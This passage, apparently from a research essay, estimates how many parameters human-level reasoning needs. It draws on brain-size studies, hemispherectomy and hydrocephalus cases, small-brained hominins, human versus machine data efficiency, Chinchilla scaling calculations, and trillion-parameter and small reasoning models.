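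Genetic studies also suggest that brain size has some effect. If it does, a DNA variant that enlarges the brain should also raise IQ, though a variant that raises IQ may do so without enlarging the brain (Lee and Morris, 2025). Jansen, Nagel and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Genome-wide meta-analysis of brain volume*, using the 24 DNA sites with the clearest effects on brain volume. All 24 affected IQ in the same direction as volume, which had about a 1 in 17 million probability of happening by chance. Of 243 sites with clear effects on IQ, only 62 percent affected brain volume in the same direction. The agreement among the brain-volume sites weakens when larger studies add more of them. Lee and Morris suspect that volume is partly a proxy for something else, possibly the number of neurons in certain regions.

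### A weak correlation and a large effect

The standard deviation of brain volume is about 10 percent of the average, and that of IQ is 15 points. The correlation between the two is 0.24, so people whose brains are 10 percent smaller than average have IQs about 3.6 points lower on average (0.24 × 15).

A chimpanzee's brain is about 72 percent smaller than a person's, a gap roughly seven times the typical difference between two people. Even if each lost gram lowered IQ by the same small amount, the total drop would be 26 IQ points, enough to put someone of average IQ below about 96 percent of people. Brain size explains little of the variation in IQ among people because their brains are fairly similar in size, while wiring, schooling and much else vary a lot. The effect of size could also be much steeper in brains smaller than any healthy person's.

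On the same slope, the expected IQ for a brain 30 percent below average, or about 1,000 grams, is 89, and nearly a quarter of people with such brains would still score above 100. The French novelist Anatole France, who won the Nobel Prize in 1921, had a brain of 1,017 grams when he died at 80, about half the weight of the Russian novelist Ivan Turgenev's, which was 2,012 grams. France's brain had probably been heavier when he was writing his best books, since brains shrink in old age. If synapses increase in proportion to mass, his brain lowers the bound by a factor of at most 1.4.

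This estimate assumes that the slope stays the same for unusually small brains, which may be wrong. *Head circumference and intelligence, schooling, employment, and income* describes a study of two-year-olds in which a head circumference more than three standard deviations below average predicted lower intelligence later in childhood, but a circumference two to three standard deviations below average did not.

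People with primary microcephaly, a genetic condition in which the embryo produces too few neurons, can have brains about a third of the normal adult size, close to a chimpanzee's. Many learn to talk, which no chimpanzee does, and this suggests that a very small human brain can support language. Most have an intellectual disability, though, so these cases don't lower the bound for higher reasoning.

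### Living with one hemisphere

Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect one hemisphere of a child's brain to stop severe epilepsy. This operation, a hemispherectomy, leaves the cerebellum in place and usually some of the deeper structures too. Since most synapses are in the cortex, about half of the brain's synapses remain in use.

Pulsifer, Brandt and colleagues (2004), in *The Cognitive Outcome of Hemispherectomy in 71 Children*, followed patients from Johns Hopkins Hospital for an average of 5.4 years after surgery. Nearly all had lost only the cortex of one hemisphere. The researchers had IQ scores from before and after surgery for 53 patients.

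| Cause of the epilepsy | Patients | Average IQ before | Average IQ after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rasmussen syndrome, a progressive inflammation of one hemisphere | 31 | 80.5 | 75.7 |
| Cortex that formed abnormally before birth | 15 | 40.6 | 40.1 |
| Strokes or malformed blood vessels | 7 | 72.7 | 78.7 |

IQ changed by less than 15 points in 34 of the 53 children, fell by at least that much in 11, and rose by at least that much in 8. Pulsifer and colleagues concluded that the disease affected the outcome far more than the operation did. The children whose cortex had formed abnormally did worst, perhaps because the other hemisphere was abnormal too.

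A healthy second hemisphere may add more than these cases suggest. The children already had low scores before surgery, when one hemisphere was diseased and its seizures may have been disrupting the other. The tissue removed was probably contributing little. To measure what a healthy hemisphere adds, we would need to know how the same children would have developed without the disease.

More recent results also show typical scores well below average. *Global Neurocognitive Outcomes and Daily Living Skills after Pediatric Hemispherectomy* (Paul, 2026) gives preliminary figures for 35 patients, whose IQs ranged from 42 to 98. The average IQ was 80.9 after surgery on the right side and 63.1 after surgery on the left, which handles language in most people. The study excluded people who could not speak and those with major malformations in the remaining hemisphere, so patients in general probably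 do worse. *The spectrum of long-term cognitive and functional outcome after hemispherectomy in childhood* (van Schooneveld and Braun) describes outcomes from profound disability to low normal cognition.

For an upper bound, however, the best cases matter more than the average. In the Johns Hopkins group, two patients with strokes or malformed blood vessels had surgery on the left side. Their IQs averaged 93.5, and given the reported spread, their individual scores work out to 108 and 79.

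Kliemann, Adolphs and colleagues (2021), in *Reorganization of the Social Brain*, tested four adults who had lost most of the function of one hemisphere. All four had finished high school. The three with right-side surgery had an average IQ of 93.7. They scored about 100 on verbal tasks but 84 on perceptual ones, so they had lost some ability. *Modified Vertical Parasagittal Sub-Insular Hemispherotomy* reports that two patients in another group completed university, but gives no test scores.

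Patients described as "normal" can still score well below average. *The role of early immunotherapy in Rasmussen's encephalitis*, for example, counts a verbal IQ above 70 as normal, although about 98 percent of people score higher than that.

The age at which someone loses a hemisphere also matters, because learning may take more synapses than using what one has learned. *Case Report* (Fisher, Albrechtsen and colleagues, 2022) describes a middle-aged man who had learned to reason with two hemispheres and was functioning well six years after a stroke and surgery left him with one working hemisphere. People who never had a second hemisphere provide better evidence about learning. *Hemihydranencephaly* reviews cases in which one hemisphere was missing from birth and concludes that a single hemisphere is enough for higher cognitive functions to develop. One of the adults whom Kliemann and colleagues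 tested had surgery at three months, long before anyone learns to reason.

The best cases therefore support halving the bound, both for learning to reason and for reasoning afterwards. The main doubt is how demanding these people's reasoning was, since a near-average IQ and a high school diploma don't show that someone can follow a difficult proof. The university graduates are stronger evidence of demanding reasoning.

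These patients are also relevant to premise 4, that reasoning came mostly from enlarging an ape-like brain. Someone who completes university with one hemisphere has about 8 billion cortical neurons, roughly as many as a gorilla is thought to have.

The number of cortical neurons alone can't explain human reasoning, or gorillas would reason about as well as these patients. Something else must contribute, such as more synapses per neuron, different wiring, or language and schooling. Of these, different wiring would most directly support a loose bound.

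### Hydrocephalus

In hydrocephalus, fluid builds up in the ventricles, the cavities inside the brain, and presses the surrounding tissue against the skull. In 1980 *Science* ran an article, "Is Your Brain Really Necessary?", about the work of John Lorber, a paediatrician in Sheffield. Lorber described a student with an IQ of 126 and a first-class degree in mathematics. He said the student's scan showed a layer of tissue about a millimetre thick where most people have 4.5 centimetres, but he could not say whether the brain weighed 50 grams or 150. If he was right, the upper bound on parameters would be 9 to 28 times lower.

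But Lorber never published the student's scans or test results, and nobody has since documented a comparable case. A later paper on hydrocephalus and resilience included brain scans copied from elsewhere, and the journal retracted it.

The best documented of the often-cited cases is a French civil servant whom Lionel Feuillet and colleagues described in *The Lancet* in 2007. He was 44, married and had two children, and his scans showed huge ventricles with a thin rim of tissue around them. His IQ was 75, lower than about 95 percent of people's. His case is good evidence that someone with a badly distorted brain can hold a job and raise a family, but not that they can do mathematics.

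A thin rim can also hold more tissue than it appears to. Suppose the brain is a ball with a radius of 7 centimetres, and fluid fills a central ball with a radius of 5 centimetres. Fluid would take up about half the area of a scan through the centre, but the surrounding 2 centimetres of tissue would still make up 64 percent of the brain's volume (1 − 5³/7³). If the condition starts in infancy, before the skull bones have fused, the head can also expand and make room for more tissue.

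Pressure can flatten tissue and stretch its fibres without killing most of the neurons. In animal experiments, hydrocephalus damaged the white matter most and largely spared the cell bodies in the cortex. When surgeons drain the fluid through a tube called a shunt, the compressed tissue often thickens again within months. Adults cannot grow billions of new cortical neurons, so when an adult's tissue thickens again, most of its neurons must have survived the compression.

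Researchers can't use hydrocephalus to lower the bound by a reliable factor until they count the neurons or synapses of someone who had reasoned normally with a hydrocephalic brain.

### *Homo floresiensis* and *Homo naledi*

Two extinct human species had brains near ape size when other hominins had much larger brains. *Homo floresiensis* lived on the Indonesian island of Flores and stood about a metre tall. Its only known skull held a brain of about 426 ml, and its bones at Liang Bua cave are between 60,000 and 100,000 years old. The cave also contained thousands of stone tools and the bones of a small extinct relative of elephants, and some of those bones had cut marks.

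The discoverers proposed in 2004 that *floresiensis* hunted these animals and used fire. But cut marks can't show whether it hunted the animals or scavenged them. The clearest evidence of fire in the cave is only about 41,000 years old and probably came from modern humans. The tools are mostly simple flakes.

Some researchers argued that the skull belonged to a modern human with a growth disorder. Most specialists now accept that it came from a separate species, because the same individual had ape-like wrist bones and similar small fossils from about 700,000 years ago were found elsewhere on Flores. The dispute over the species' abilities is therefore mainly about what mental skills its tools required.

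*Homo naledi* lived in southern Africa between about 335,000 and 236,000 years ago and had a brain of 465 to 610 ml. Lee Berger and colleagues found the remains of at least 15 individuals deep in the Rising Star cave system and argued in 2015 that other *H. naledi* had put the bodies there. In 2023 they also argued that the species had dug graves and engraved the cave walls.

Reviewers found the evidence for burial inadequate, and critics objected that the sediment did not show that anyone had dug pits. A revised paper persuaded some reviewers in 2025. Nobody has dated the engravings, so later people could have made them, and some critics think the marks may be natural.

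Compared with a modern brain of 1,400 ml, the *floresiensis* brain would lower the bound by a factor of 3.3 and the *naledi* brain by a factor of 2.3 to 3, but only for what these species did. Making flakes does not meet the strict definition of higher reasoning, since hominins with ape-sized brains made stone tools 3.3 million years ago. Burial would suggest planning and shared customs, but neither requires the abstract reasoning needed for a ten-step proof.

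### How far the bound falls

| Evidence | Factor | Upper bound, starting from 10¹⁴ | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy people with small brains | up to 1.4 | 7 × 10¹³ | Brain mass may be a poor guide to the number of synapses |
| People with one hemisphere | 2 | 5 × 10¹³ | Good outcomes are uncommon, and few reports test demanding reasoning |
| Hydrocephalus | none established | 10¹⁴ | Nobody knows how many neurons or synapses the patients had |
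| *Homo naledi* | 2.3 to 3 | 3 to 4 × 10¹³ | The burials and engravings are in dispute, and neither requires higher reasoning |
| *Homo floresiensis* | 3.3 | 3 × 10¹³ | Its known tools do not require higher reasoning |

The evidence from modern humans supports lowering the bound by about a factor of two. We can't multiply the factor for small brains by the factor for damaged ones, because nobody has described a person who started with an unusually small brain, lost half of it and still reasoned normally.

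A factor of two is small compared with the uncertainty about how many parameters the brain is equivalent to. Estimates range from about 3 × 10¹¹ to 10¹⁵, a factor of more than 3,000. At six parameters per synapse, for example, one hemisphere is equivalent to 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, which is three times the bound for a whole brain at one parameter per synapse.

The halving is useful because it applies however many parameters a synapse is equivalent to. But lowering the limit to the sizes of the systems discussed in the 2025 exchange, 1 trillion and 27 million parameters, would take reductions of a hundredfold and nearly four millionfold. No well-documented case of a small or damaged human brain comes close to supporting either reduction.

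## Human learning as proof that efficient learning is possible

Testingthewaters called the brain an existence proof in 2025, referring to how people learn rather than how large their brains are. People learn to talk and reason from far less data than a language model trains on, so it must be possible to learn that efficiently.

People learn from the language one child hears, so that much language is enough. The argument for the upper bound on parameters has the same form. But the human example doesn't explain why people need so little data. The reason might be the brain's learning algorithm, its inborn wiring or its size. If it is size, a small machine could copy the algorithm and still need more data.

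### Byrnes's undiscovered algorithm

Steven Byrnes made the most ambitious version of the argument in 2025. In his view, the cortex is more or less a single learning algorithm that runs in about 100 million similar units and starts out random. The genome is too small to specify a complicated design, and little evolution separates us from chimpanzees. Yet people with this one brain design invented farming, science and rockets, which have no obvious connection to life on the African savannah. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about what the layers of the cortex do, and nobody has turned any of them into a program that can do what a cortex does. Byrnes infers that a very powerful learning algorithm has yet to be discovered.

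He also cites deaf children in Nicaragua who had not grown up with a grammatical language but created a sign language with its own grammar. A language model that starts from random values and never sees a grammatical sentence would not produce one. But children who produce grammar that nobody taught them may have some inborn preparation for it, in which case the learning algorithm would explain less of their ability.

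Byrnes guesses that the right algorithm could train a human-level system from scratch on about one gaming graphics card, perhaps over many months, using about a thousandth of the computing that went into the largest language models of 2022. A card with 32 gigabytes of memory holds at most 64 billion parameters at four bits each, so his guess also implies a system more than a thousand times smaller than the 10¹⁴ bound. He has since said that he bases the guess mostly on his estimate of how much computing the brain does, rather than on sample efficiency (how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of skill). Human learning is proof only that the cortex's algorithm works with all of the cortex's synapses, not that it would work in a system this small.

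### How much language a person hears

In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026), Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, compared how much language people and AI models learn from. He assumed that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. Over 18 years of 16-hour days, that comes to about 210 million words, which he rounded to 200 million tokens (the words or parts of words that language models process). Leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. That is 50,000 times as much as the person at 10 trillion tokens, and a million times as much at 200 trillion.

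Estimates for younger children are lower. Kotar and Tuckute (2025), in *Model Connectomes*, estimate that a child is exposed to about 100 million tokens, or 75 million words, by age 10. All these figures are rough, but doubling or halving them would make little difference to a gap that is at least 50,000-fold.

Patel also compares how people and machines learn physical skills. A teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice. He estimates that Waymo and Tesla have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data, even if all 16 earlier years of the teenager's life count as training. A person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours, but millions of hours of recorded demonstrations have not been enough for robots to carry out complex, open-ended tasks on their own.

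A 2026 LessWrong essay argued that most of this gap disappears in a fair comparison. The essayist thinks people have several advantages that don't depend on a better learning rule: they know a lot before they start, take in much more than words, practise in their imagination and have much larger networks.

### Knowledge from before the task

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much players rely on what they already know. They built a game where a character must collect a key and reach a door while avoiding spikes and a monster. They then made versions that changed how things looked, or in one case how the ladders worked, but kept the same layout and shortest route. A different group of 120 people played each of the main versions, with no instructions about the goal.

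| What the researchers hid or changed | Average time | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 minutes | 3.3 |
| How to climb a ladder | 3.6 minutes | 6 |
| What each object is | 4.3 minutes | 11.1 |
| Which surfaces a player can stand on or climb | 4.7 minutes | 10.7 |
| The same, with every platform and ladder looking different | 7.6 minutes | 14.8 |
| What each object is, and which blocks are objects at all | 7.7 minutes | 20.2 |
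| All the visual clues about objects at once | 20 minutes | 40 |

In the last version people moved almost at random, and so many gave up that the researchers had to raise the pay. Some who finished said they did so only by memorizing the game. Much of people's apparent speed at learning this game therefore came from already knowing about keys, ladders and monsters.

This game was too large for the learning programs of the time, so Dubey and colleagues compared people with a program on a simpler one. People finished it in about 3,000 key presses, or 6,500 after the researchers disguised the objects. The program needed about 4 million either way. The disguise cut the human advantage from about 1,300-fold to 600-fold, leaving most of it unexplained. Even with the objects disguised, players had some prior knowledge, such as that things fall and that the right arrow key moves a character right.

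Earlier experience also doesn't help explain the gap in language, because Patel's 200 million tokens already include every word a person has heard since birth. The only earlier source of knowledge about language is evolution, and Patel points out that the genome is far too small to hold the parameters of a trained model. He thinks evolution more likely supplied good settings for learning and the goals that learning serves.

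Kotar and Tuckute tested how much a network could gain from a small inheritance. They trained a language model on 4 billion tokens, removed the weakest 20 percent of its connections, and reset every remaining weight to the same size, keeping only whether it was positive or negative. They repeated these steps until about a quarter of the connections were left. A new model that inherited this wiring and trained on 100 million tokens, about as many as a ten-year-old has heard, did better than a model with all its connections and no inheritance. A larger version that started with 417 million weights and kept 109 million did about as well as an ordinary 124-million-weight model trained on 40 times as much text.

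So inherited wiring can greatly reduce the data needed for learning without storing any finished knowledge. But the larger model's wiring takes about 57 megabytes to record, at roughly 1.1 bits for each original connection. The genome could not hold a similar list for 10¹⁴ synapses. It could hold only rules for growing the wiring, and this experiment did not include a search for such rules.

Another of Patel's objections to explaining the gap by prior knowledge is that trained models have plenty of it and still learn new skills slowly. An educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn another programming language, yet AI companies pay hundreds of experts to write examples for each skill, and a model may attempt a practice problem thousands of times. The LessWrong essayist answers that a trained model can often pick up a new notation from one example in its prompt. Both are right,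 but about different kinds of learning. The prompt changes what the model does without changing its parameters, so the model loses the new skill when the conversation ends.

### Sensory data

Children also see, hear and touch things. The essayist estimated that the eyes alone send the brain about 12 million bits of distinct information per second. By age 12 that adds up to 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits, about 15 times the information in 40 trillion text tokens. If this is the right measure, children get more data than language models do.

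Patel's estimate is far lower. He puts everything a person senses before adulthood at tens to hundreds of billions of tokens, perhaps a thousandth of what a large model is trained on. The two estimates differ mainly because most visual input is repetitive. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, Gwern gives the example of someone who sits in a room looking at a screen, and notes that an image can usually be represented by a few hundred or a thousand tokens. At one new 500-token image per second, a 12-year-old would have seen about 100 billion tokens, which is within Patel's range.

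The best evidence comes from people who lack one of these senses. Byrnes believes that more than 99 percent of the data the senses send to the brain is visual. By that estimate, people blind from birth would get less than 1 percent of the usual amount, but they are generally as intelligent as sighted people. Deaf people who rely on sign language and reading take in language only when they are looking at it. Patel concludes that they get far fewer than 200 million tokens, and they reason as well as anyone else.

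These cases are strong evidence that the volume of sensory data does not explain human intelligence. They are weaker evidence that the senses hardly matter, because people can often learn the same thing in several ways. A blind child can learn the shape of a cup by holding it. But if a small amount of experience through touch is enough, people must be learning a great deal from it, and how they do so still needs to be explained.

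### Practice in the imagination

A program can also learn from less real experience by building a world model, which predicts what each action leads to, and then practising on those predictions. EfficientZero V2, which works this way, had about two hours of play to learn each of 26 Atari games, and it beat the human reference score in 15. Dreamer 4 learned to find diamonds in Minecraft from 2,500 hours of recorded human play, without playing the real game, and beat earlier programs that had used 100 times as much data.

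People seem to do something similar when they plan a move or go over a mistake, whereas developers of language models have mostly trained them on real attempts at a task. World models may therefore be part of what is missing. But EfficientZero V2 did very badly in games where rewards are rare. In Private Eye, it scored 100 points, compared with about 70,000 for a person.

Byrnes also expects the missing algorithm to use a world model, but he thinks imagined practice should be included in the count. If a chess program needed only 100 real games to learn the rules and then played 40 million in its own simulation, he would still want to know about the 40 million. People also don't get imagined practice on top of a full day's experience, because someone replaying a memory pays little attention to anything else.

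Imagined practice replaces data with computing. If this is how people learn from so little data, their learning shows that little data is needed but gives no reason to think the same of computing. The essayist draws this conclusion and doubts that a human-level system could be trained on anything close to one gaming graphics card.

### Testing the size explanation

Larger networks generally need less data to reach the same level of error. If a synapse is worth one parameter and leading models have about 5 trillion parameters, as Patel guesses, the brain is 20 times larger than those models. The essayist notes that Tesla's onboard computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most 32 billion parameters, so the brain is more than 3,000 times larger than the car's network. Tesla may need billions of miles of driving data partly because its network is so small.

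Byrnes replied that nobody knows how to train a network of any size to drive the way humans learn to. If size were the only obstacle, researchers could give a huge network 18 years' worth of varied experience in simulations, books and videos, then teach it to drive in 30 hours. He thinks someone would already have done this if it were possible, because it would be much easier than what Waymo and Tesla do. The essayist agreed that some ideas are missing, but saw a 60 percent chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of real driving.

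For language models, we can estimate how much data extra size could save. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the paper that introduced a model called Chinchilla, fitted this formula to the results of many training runs:

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The second term is the extra error from having too few parameters, and the third is the extra error from having too little data.

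Training takes about 6ND operations, so on a fixed computing budget a larger network has to make do with less data. As *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) sets out, the best split comes from writing D in terms of N and the budget, then finding the N at which the loss stops falling. At that point:

a × A/Nᵃ = b × B/Dᵇ

The size term is therefore b/a times the data term, and together they equal (1 + b/a) × B/Dᵇ. Now suppose the number of parameters becomes infinite. The size term disappears, so the data term alone can be as large as both terms were before, and the loss will be the same. If D′ is the new, smaller amount of data:

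B/D′ᵇ = (1 + b/a) × B/Dᵇ, which gives D/D′ = (1 + b/a)^(1/b)

With the paper's exponents, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28, the saving is about 8.5, which Patel rounds to 10. The result doesn't depend much on the exact fit. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) set the two exponents equal and got 0.353, which makes the saving about 7.

Even an infinitely large network would therefore need only 8.5 times less data, while people need at least 50,000 times less. That leaves a factor of almost 6,000 unexplained. A network 20 times larger, like the brain in Patel's comparison, would need only 4.5 times less data. Patel concludes that people must be "on a different scaling curve altogether".

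### How far to trust the formula

The factor of 8.5 applies only to models that start from the best split between parameters and data, which for Chinchilla was about 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this ratio gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but developers often train a smaller model on far more data because it is cheaper to run. If a model has a tenth of the best number of parameters and ten times the data, infinite parameters would cut the data it needs by a factor of about 200, by the same formula. Some of the apparent waste of data is therefore deliberate. The factor of 8.5 may still be about right for the very largest models, since 100 trillion tokens for 5 trillion parameters is 20 tokens per parameter.

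Extrapolation is a more serious problem. In *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026), researchers fitted the Chinchilla formula to smaller training runs and used it to predict the losses of larger ones. The predictions got worse as the gap in compute between the two groups widened, and even the largest gap reported was far smaller than an extrapolation to infinity would involve.

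The comparison with people also doesn't hold loss equal. Gwern notes that even GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, seems to predict the next token better than people do. People therefore reason well despite a loss that would be poor for a language model. Perhaps language models use much of their data to learn things that help with prediction but hardly matter for reasoning. If so, the formula doesn't show what reasoning requires.

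Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, tested what extra size can do when data is scarce. They gave their models 200 million tokens of web text, the same amount that Patel estimates for a person, and let them go through it many times. With the usual settings, a network of 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one of 600 million because it overfitted, meaning that it learned accidental details of the training text. They prevented this with weight decay, a setting that keeps the weights small, at up to 30 times its normal strength. Loss then fell steadily as the networks grew:

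L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02 (with N in billions)

Adding parameters reduces the loss faster here than in the Chinchilla formula, but the benefit also runs out sooner. At 1.4 billion parameters the second term is only about 0.035, so by this estimate even an infinite network would be hardly any better. The usual method would need an estimated 2.29 times as much data to match the infinite network. Averaging the predictions of many separately trained networks, each of them very large, raised that figure to 5.17.

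Better training helped more with mathematics. Kim and colleagues trained eight copies of an existing 3-billion-parameter model on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. Together the copies averaged 40.6 percent on three mathematics tests. A single copy trained in the standard way on 73 billion tokens got 39.2 percent.

These results suggest that ordinary training wastes data, as the LessWrong essayist argues, and that 8.5 is not a hard limit. But the measured savings are thousands of times too small to explain the human advantage. The experiment also tested only four network sizes, all at least 70,000 times smaller than the brain if each synapse counts as one parameter, and the results could differ at untested sizes.

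### Gwern's oversized networks

Gwern thinks brains generalise well because they are so large relative to the data they learn from. A language model trained at the Chinchilla ratio has one parameter for every 20 tokens, while a person has about 500,000 synapses for every token heard by adulthood. Gwern suggests that current language models reach a low loss by memorising facts and statistical shortcuts, which work on familiar questions but fail on unfamiliar ones, and that a much larger network with the right training could find the simpler rule behind the examples.

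Gwern offers a phenomenon called grokking as a counterexample to the usual expectation that such a network would memorize everything. Researchers trained a small network on a simple arithmetic problem, and it soon memorized all the training examples but failed on new ones. After much more training, it sometimes began to get the new ones right too, because it had learned a general method. Weight decay makes this more likely, since memorized answers tend to need large weights. Gwern proposes that a vast network has more paths from memorizing to generalizing, and that repeated periods of large weight changes would "catapult" it out of solutions that only memorize.

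This would explain why people forget so much yet reason well. Gwern also cites people with extraordinary memories, such as Kim Peek, who could not explain many common proverbs. This evidence is anecdotal, and Peek's brain was abnormal in other ways, so his memory may not have caused his difficulty with abstraction.

Gwern prefers this explanation partly because the alternatives have done badly. Since 1949, researchers have proposed learning rules that a brain could plausibly use, but none has done better than backpropagation, the standard method for training artificial networks. Children also don't seem to choose their data especially well, since they will watch the same video hundreds of times. But nobody knows the brain's actual learning rule, so the failure of the proposed rules to beat backpropagation is weak evidence against Byrnes.

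Gwern also raises a problem with the idea. If larger networks learn more from each example, large-brained animals should grow up quickly, but apes, elephants and people have long childhoods. Gwern answers that this kind of training takes many sequential steps and looks unsuccessful until late. A reader objected that oversizing is unnecessary because a network with well-chosen weight decay can learn general rules smoothly, without memorizing first. Kim and colleagues' results partly fit that objection. Their loss fell steadily once they had tuned the weight decay, but larger networks still did better.

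Gwern considers the whole proposal unlikely but suggests testing it directly by training a network of 10 trillion to more than 100 trillion parameters on about 100 million words of varied text. A cheaper first step would be to look for a training method that makes a small model improve faster on the hardest arithmetic problems. Gwern considers Chinchilla's formula irrelevant to such networks because their training would be so different. This difference is a fair reason not to rule the proposal out, but it also means that no measured trend supports it.

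### Fewer parameters or less data

The brain proves that a network with about 10¹⁴ synapses can learn from about 200 million words, but not that a much smaller network could learn from the same number. If size is what makes people efficient learners, a smaller network would need more data. Testingthewaters's forecast was about a small network that would learn from experience as efficiently as a person does, so it needed to save on both parameters and data.

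The Chinchilla formula gives a rough estimate of how much more training data a smaller model needs to make up for its size. The table starts from a model with the best split of compute between parameters and data, and shows how much data models of other sizes would need to reach the same loss.

| Parameters | Training data needed |
|---|---|
| Infinite | 0.12 times as much |
| 20 times as many | 0.22 times as much |
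| The same number | The same amount |
| Half as many | 2.4 times as much |
| A fifth as many | 26 times as much |
| A tenth as many | about 850,000 times as much |
| Less than about a tenth | No amount is enough |

The limit in the last row is (1 + a/b)^(1/a), or about 10.4, which is the earlier result with the roles of parameters and data swapped. In a model smaller than this limit, the error from having too few parameters alone exceeds the original model's two error terms combined. The row above is so close to the limit that a slight change in the exponents would greatly change its figure.

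These numbers measure prediction across all kinds of text, so they don't set a minimum size for reasoning. A small model could be worse than a large one at predicting celebrity news and still follow a proof. But if reasoning depends on size in a similar way, every reduction in parameters makes it harder to match human sample efficiency. Someone who attributes that efficiency to the brain's 10¹⁴ synapses cannot also use it as evidence that a far smaller network would learn as efficiently.

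Byrnes avoids this conflict because he attributes the efficiency to the algorithm, which could in principle let a small system learn quickly. Gwern avoids it by proposing to train a huge network and then prune it to a much smaller one. In that case, the brain's size would be needed to learn from one childhood's data but not to reason afterwards.

Kim and colleagues did this on a small scale. They used eight networks with 2.4 billion parameters in total to generate text, then trained a single network of 300 million parameters on a mixture of that text and the original 200 million tokens. The small network kept 83 percent of the improvement that the group of eight had over the best ordinary network of its own size. More surprisingly, when the text came from a single teacher network of only 300 million parameters, a student of the same size matched the loss the researchers had estimated for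 an infinitely large network trained without a teacher. Here a better procedure replaced extra parameters entirely, as Byrnes would hope, but the gain was equivalent to only about twice as much data.

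## What artificial networks show about size and reasoning

An artificial network that reasons with fewer parameters than the brain has synapses is a second existence proof, and in two ways it is more useful than the brain. Engineers know how many parameters the network has, so nobody needs to estimate how many parameters a synapse is equivalent to. They also know how to build it, so unlike the brain, it sets an upper limit on the number of parameters that known methods need.

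### Models with a trillion parameters or more

Companies that publish a model's weights for anyone to download and run usually reveal its size too. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, reports that the French company Mistral published the weights of Mistral Large 4 in October 2026. Mistral considers it by far the strongest open-weight model from outside China, according to Slashdot's *Mistral Unveils New 'Le Chonk' AI Model* (2026). Guangming Online's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) counts Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July, among trillion-parameter models, though that term can also mean several trillion.

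Open models are now close to the best closed ones. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that in early September the best open model was three points behind the best closed model on an index that combines many tests. Mozilla also used data from METR, a research group that rates software tasks by how long they take a skilled person and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Open models reach a given length about 4.4 months after closed ones, and both can handle tasks of less than eight hours.

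A programming task that takes a person several hours involves planning, testing and correcting mistakes, so doing it counts as higher reasoning under all but the strictest definitions. If a model with 1 trillion parameters can do such work, the upper bound falls a hundredfold, from 10¹⁴ to 10¹² parameters. The best cases of people with one hemisphere lower it only by a factor of two. If only the larger open models are good enough, the bound is a few trillion.

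Many of these models use only some of their parameters at a time. In a "mixture of experts", a small part of the network selects which groups of weights process each token. Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2 had 1 trillion parameters but used only 32 billion for each token. The upper bound has to include the full trillion, because different tokens need different groups.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the sizes of their leading models, so the figures for those are estimates or rumours.

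| Model | Parameters | Basis for the figure | Share of 10¹⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 4 | 1 trillion | Published | 1 percent |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 1.8 trillion | Rumour | 1.8 percent |
| Leading models of mid-2026 | 5 trillion | Patel's estimate in *The data black hole at the center of AI* | 5 percent |
| Claude Mythos | 10 trillion | Rumour | 10 percent |

Models of this class can now do mathematics at the highest level. In November 2026, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. If the rumoured sizes are about right, this kind of work needs at most a tenth as many parameters as the brain has synapses. Running many copies of a model doesn't add parameters, because all the copies have the same weights, whereas each scientist in a group has a different brain.

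The same systems do some ordinary research work badly. In November 2026, Epoch AI, a group that studies AI trends, published *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, a test of six recent models on tasks from its own work. On every task, all six fell short of the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

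These failures might come from having too few parameters, which is how one commenter in the 2025 exchange explained the gap between OpenAI's o3 and the brain. They might also come from training, since a correct proof is easier to reward than good judgment about which finding matters. Epoch's test can't distinguish between these explanations, but it does show that the trillion-parameter bound covers proofs and long programming tasks, not everything a good researcher does.

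### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

The network that started the 2025 exchange, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), has 27 million parameters, about 37,000 times fewer than Mistral Large 4. It came from Sapient Intelligence, a research company in Singapore. In *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested it on Sudoku, mazes and ARC-AGI-1, a set of coloured-grid puzzles. Each ARC puzzle gives two or three examples of a grid before and after an unstated change. The solver has two attempts to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

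HRM consists of two small networks that take turns. The fast one updates its internal state several times, then the slow one updates once using the result, and the fast one starts again from there. After two such cycles, the system produces a draft answer. It then feeds its internal state back in and improves the draft, for up to 16 rounds. Each network has only four layers, but Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) calculated in *Less is More* that this repetition makes HRM equivalent to a 384-layer network. An ordinary network of that depth would need separate weights for every layer.

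The researchers started from random weights and used no text. They had about 1,000 ARC puzzles and made more by rotating, flipping and recolouring the grids. They also gave each puzzle its own label, which the network learned to associate with the puzzle's rule. To answer a test question, HRM solved 1,000 altered versions of it, reversed the alterations, and submitted the two most common answers.

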